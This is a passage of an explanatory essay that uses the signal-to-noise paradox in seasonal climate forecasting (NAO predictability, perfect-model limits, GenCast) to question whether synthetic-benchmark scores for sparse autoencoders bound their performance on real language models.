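They also adjusted some settings in JumpReLU's usual training procedure to improve its performance on synthetic data. Such tuning is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a design can do. But a design that needs special settings for the benchmark could fail the synthetic test with its ordinary settings, even if those settings work on language models.

Korznikov and colleagues are more suspicious of TopK's success than of the other designs' failures. They conclude that its success on synthetic data is an artifact of the simplified setup, because partly random versions of TopK scored almost as well on Gemma as the fully trained one. They may be right, but this evidence is weak. They argue elsewhere in the paper that good scores on these metrics can't establish that an SAE has found the right features. If so, similar scores don't show that the trained TopK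 SAE missed them.

### Whether the perfect-model score is a ceiling

A milder form of the lower-bound argument is that a tool can score no higher in reality than it does on a simulated truth. Seasonal forecasters have long assumed this about their own models, and they can check the assumption against the season that actually occurs.

They run an ensemble of forecasts for the same season from slightly different starting states. The average of the ensemble varies from year to year, and this variation is the predictable "signal". The differences between each forecast and the average are the "noise". To estimate the limit of predictability, researchers treat one forecast as if it were the real season and measure how well the ensemble average predicts it. The model has no errors relative to its own forecast, so this perfect-model score should be higher than any score against reality. Yashas, Saha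 and colleagues (2026), in *Why does the signal-to-noise paradox exist in seasonal climate predictability?*, give the usual formula for a large ensemble:

limit = √(signal variance / total variance)

The limit is a correlation, where 1 means the average predicts the ups and downs perfectly and 0 means it has no skill.

Real forecasts sometimes exceed the skill measured in perfect-model experiments. Much of the evidence concerns the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a seesaw in air pressure between the areas around Iceland and the Azores that strongly affects winters in Europe and North America. *Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019) describes a seasonal forecasting model whose average forecast correlated at only 0.18 with its own individual forecasts, significantly lower than its correlation with the real NAO. Scaife and Smith reviewed such cases in 2018, and *A hypothesis on ergodicity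 and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) summarises their finding as showing that models predict reality better than they predict themselves.

#### How a model can beat its own limit

The arithmetic is less mysterious than the name "signal-to-noise paradox" suggests. Let u be the predictable part of the NAO in a given winter, and let e and e′ be unrelated random parts, all with a variance of 1. Suppose that

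real winter = 0.6u + 0.8e

forecast winter = 0.2u + 0.98e′

The real winter and each simulated winter have a total variance of about 1. In a large ensemble the random parts average out, leaving 0.2u, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the real winter but only 0.2 with a single simulated winter. The model has the right signal at a third of its proper strength. Correlation ignores the scale of a prediction, so the weak signal doesn't reduce the real score of 0.6. It does reduce the supposed limit of 0.2, because the signal is a smaller part of each simulated winter.

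*The Signal-to-Noise Paradox for Interannual Surface Atmospheric Temperature Predictions* shows more generally that the paradox is expected when the predictable signal is relatively weaker in the model than in observations. If the model's signal is also partly wrong, it must be even weaker for the paradox to appear. In the example, if the model's signal has a correlation of only 0.5 with the real one, the real score falls to 0.3, which is still above the limit of 0.2. If the correlation is 0.3, the real score is 0.18 and the paradox disappears, even though the model is worse.

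#### Competing explanations

Explaining why the signal is too weak is harder. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where nearly 40 specialists discussed possible causes. Models may underestimate how strongly tropical conditions affect the North Atlantic. Passing storms in the models may do too little to reinforce large-scale wind patterns, or these patterns may not last long enough. The models may also misrepresent the exchange of heat between air and sea. Coarse grids could contribute to all of these problems. The participants thought that several causes probably act together and agreed that the problem remained unsolved.

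The evidence for the paradox is also uneven. Weisheimer and colleagues describe 110 years of forecasts for past winters in which the paradox appeared late in the twentieth century but not in the early or middle decades. A few extreme winters account for much of the effect. The standard measure, which compares the predictable share of the variation in reality with that in the model, is very uncertain when correlations are weak and records are short. Some reported cases could therefore be statistical accidents.

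Yashas and colleagues found the paradox over large parts of the tropics and subtropics, including in rainfall over India. They made 52 forecasts of the June to September season for each of 41 years. To test whether the limit is related to actual skill, they ranked each year's forecasts by error and computed the limit and the actual skill for groups of 21, from the best to the worst. The actual skill fell, but the limit hardly changed. They ranked the forecasts using the known outcome, so the high skill of the best groups is partly hindsight. The nearly constant limit is still a problem for anyone who uses it to judge how much a forecasting system could improve.

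They suspect that the model's faults affect both signal and noise. For example, weather systems lasting two to five days contribute only 2 to 7 percent of the rainfall variance in the model, compared with about 15 percent over India and 26 percent over the Pacific region they studied in observations. The perfect-model method can't account for such faults because it attributes all differences between forecasts to their starting states.

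The signal-to-noise paradox can also arise without a faulty model. In *A perfect-model perspective on the signal-to-noise paradox*, Donat, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) took both the truth and the starting states for their forecasts from one long simulation by the model that made the forecasts. This identical-twin experiment had no model error, yet the forecasts still predicted the truth better than they predicted any of their own members. Donat and colleagues traced this to the way researchers join forecasts from different starting dates into one series. Each year of a continuous simulation depends on the year before, but joining separate forecasts breaks that connection, so the joined series has different statistical properties from the simulated truth.

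The paradox also appears in GenCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) compares it with ECMWF's physics-based seasonal system over 20 years. Both underestimated how much the NAO varies. ECMWF's forecasts correlated with the real NAO at 0.25, and GenCast's at 0.37 or 0.42, depending on how the researchers supplied sea surface temperatures. Twenty values are too few to establish that GenCast is better, but its weak signal suggests that the equations of physics-based models are not the only cause of the paradox.

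#### What this means for a score on synthetic activations

A simulated world can be less predictable than the real one, and synthetic activations can likewise be harder to interpret than real ones. If features are stronger relative to the interference between them in a language model than in SynthSAEBench, an SAE could exceed the benchmark's F1 of 0.88 on the real model. That score would then not be an upper bound on real performance, just as the seasonal forecasters' limit was not an upper bound on the skill of real forecasts.

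Forecasters discovered their mistake because they could compute the same correlation for real and simulated winters. SAE researchers can't yet make that comparison, because computing an F1 score requires a list of the true features, which they don't have for real models. They can still test whether a failure is robust by varying the overlap, the number of features present and the width of the SAE. It is much safer to abandon a design that fails across the whole plausible range than one that fails at a single setting.
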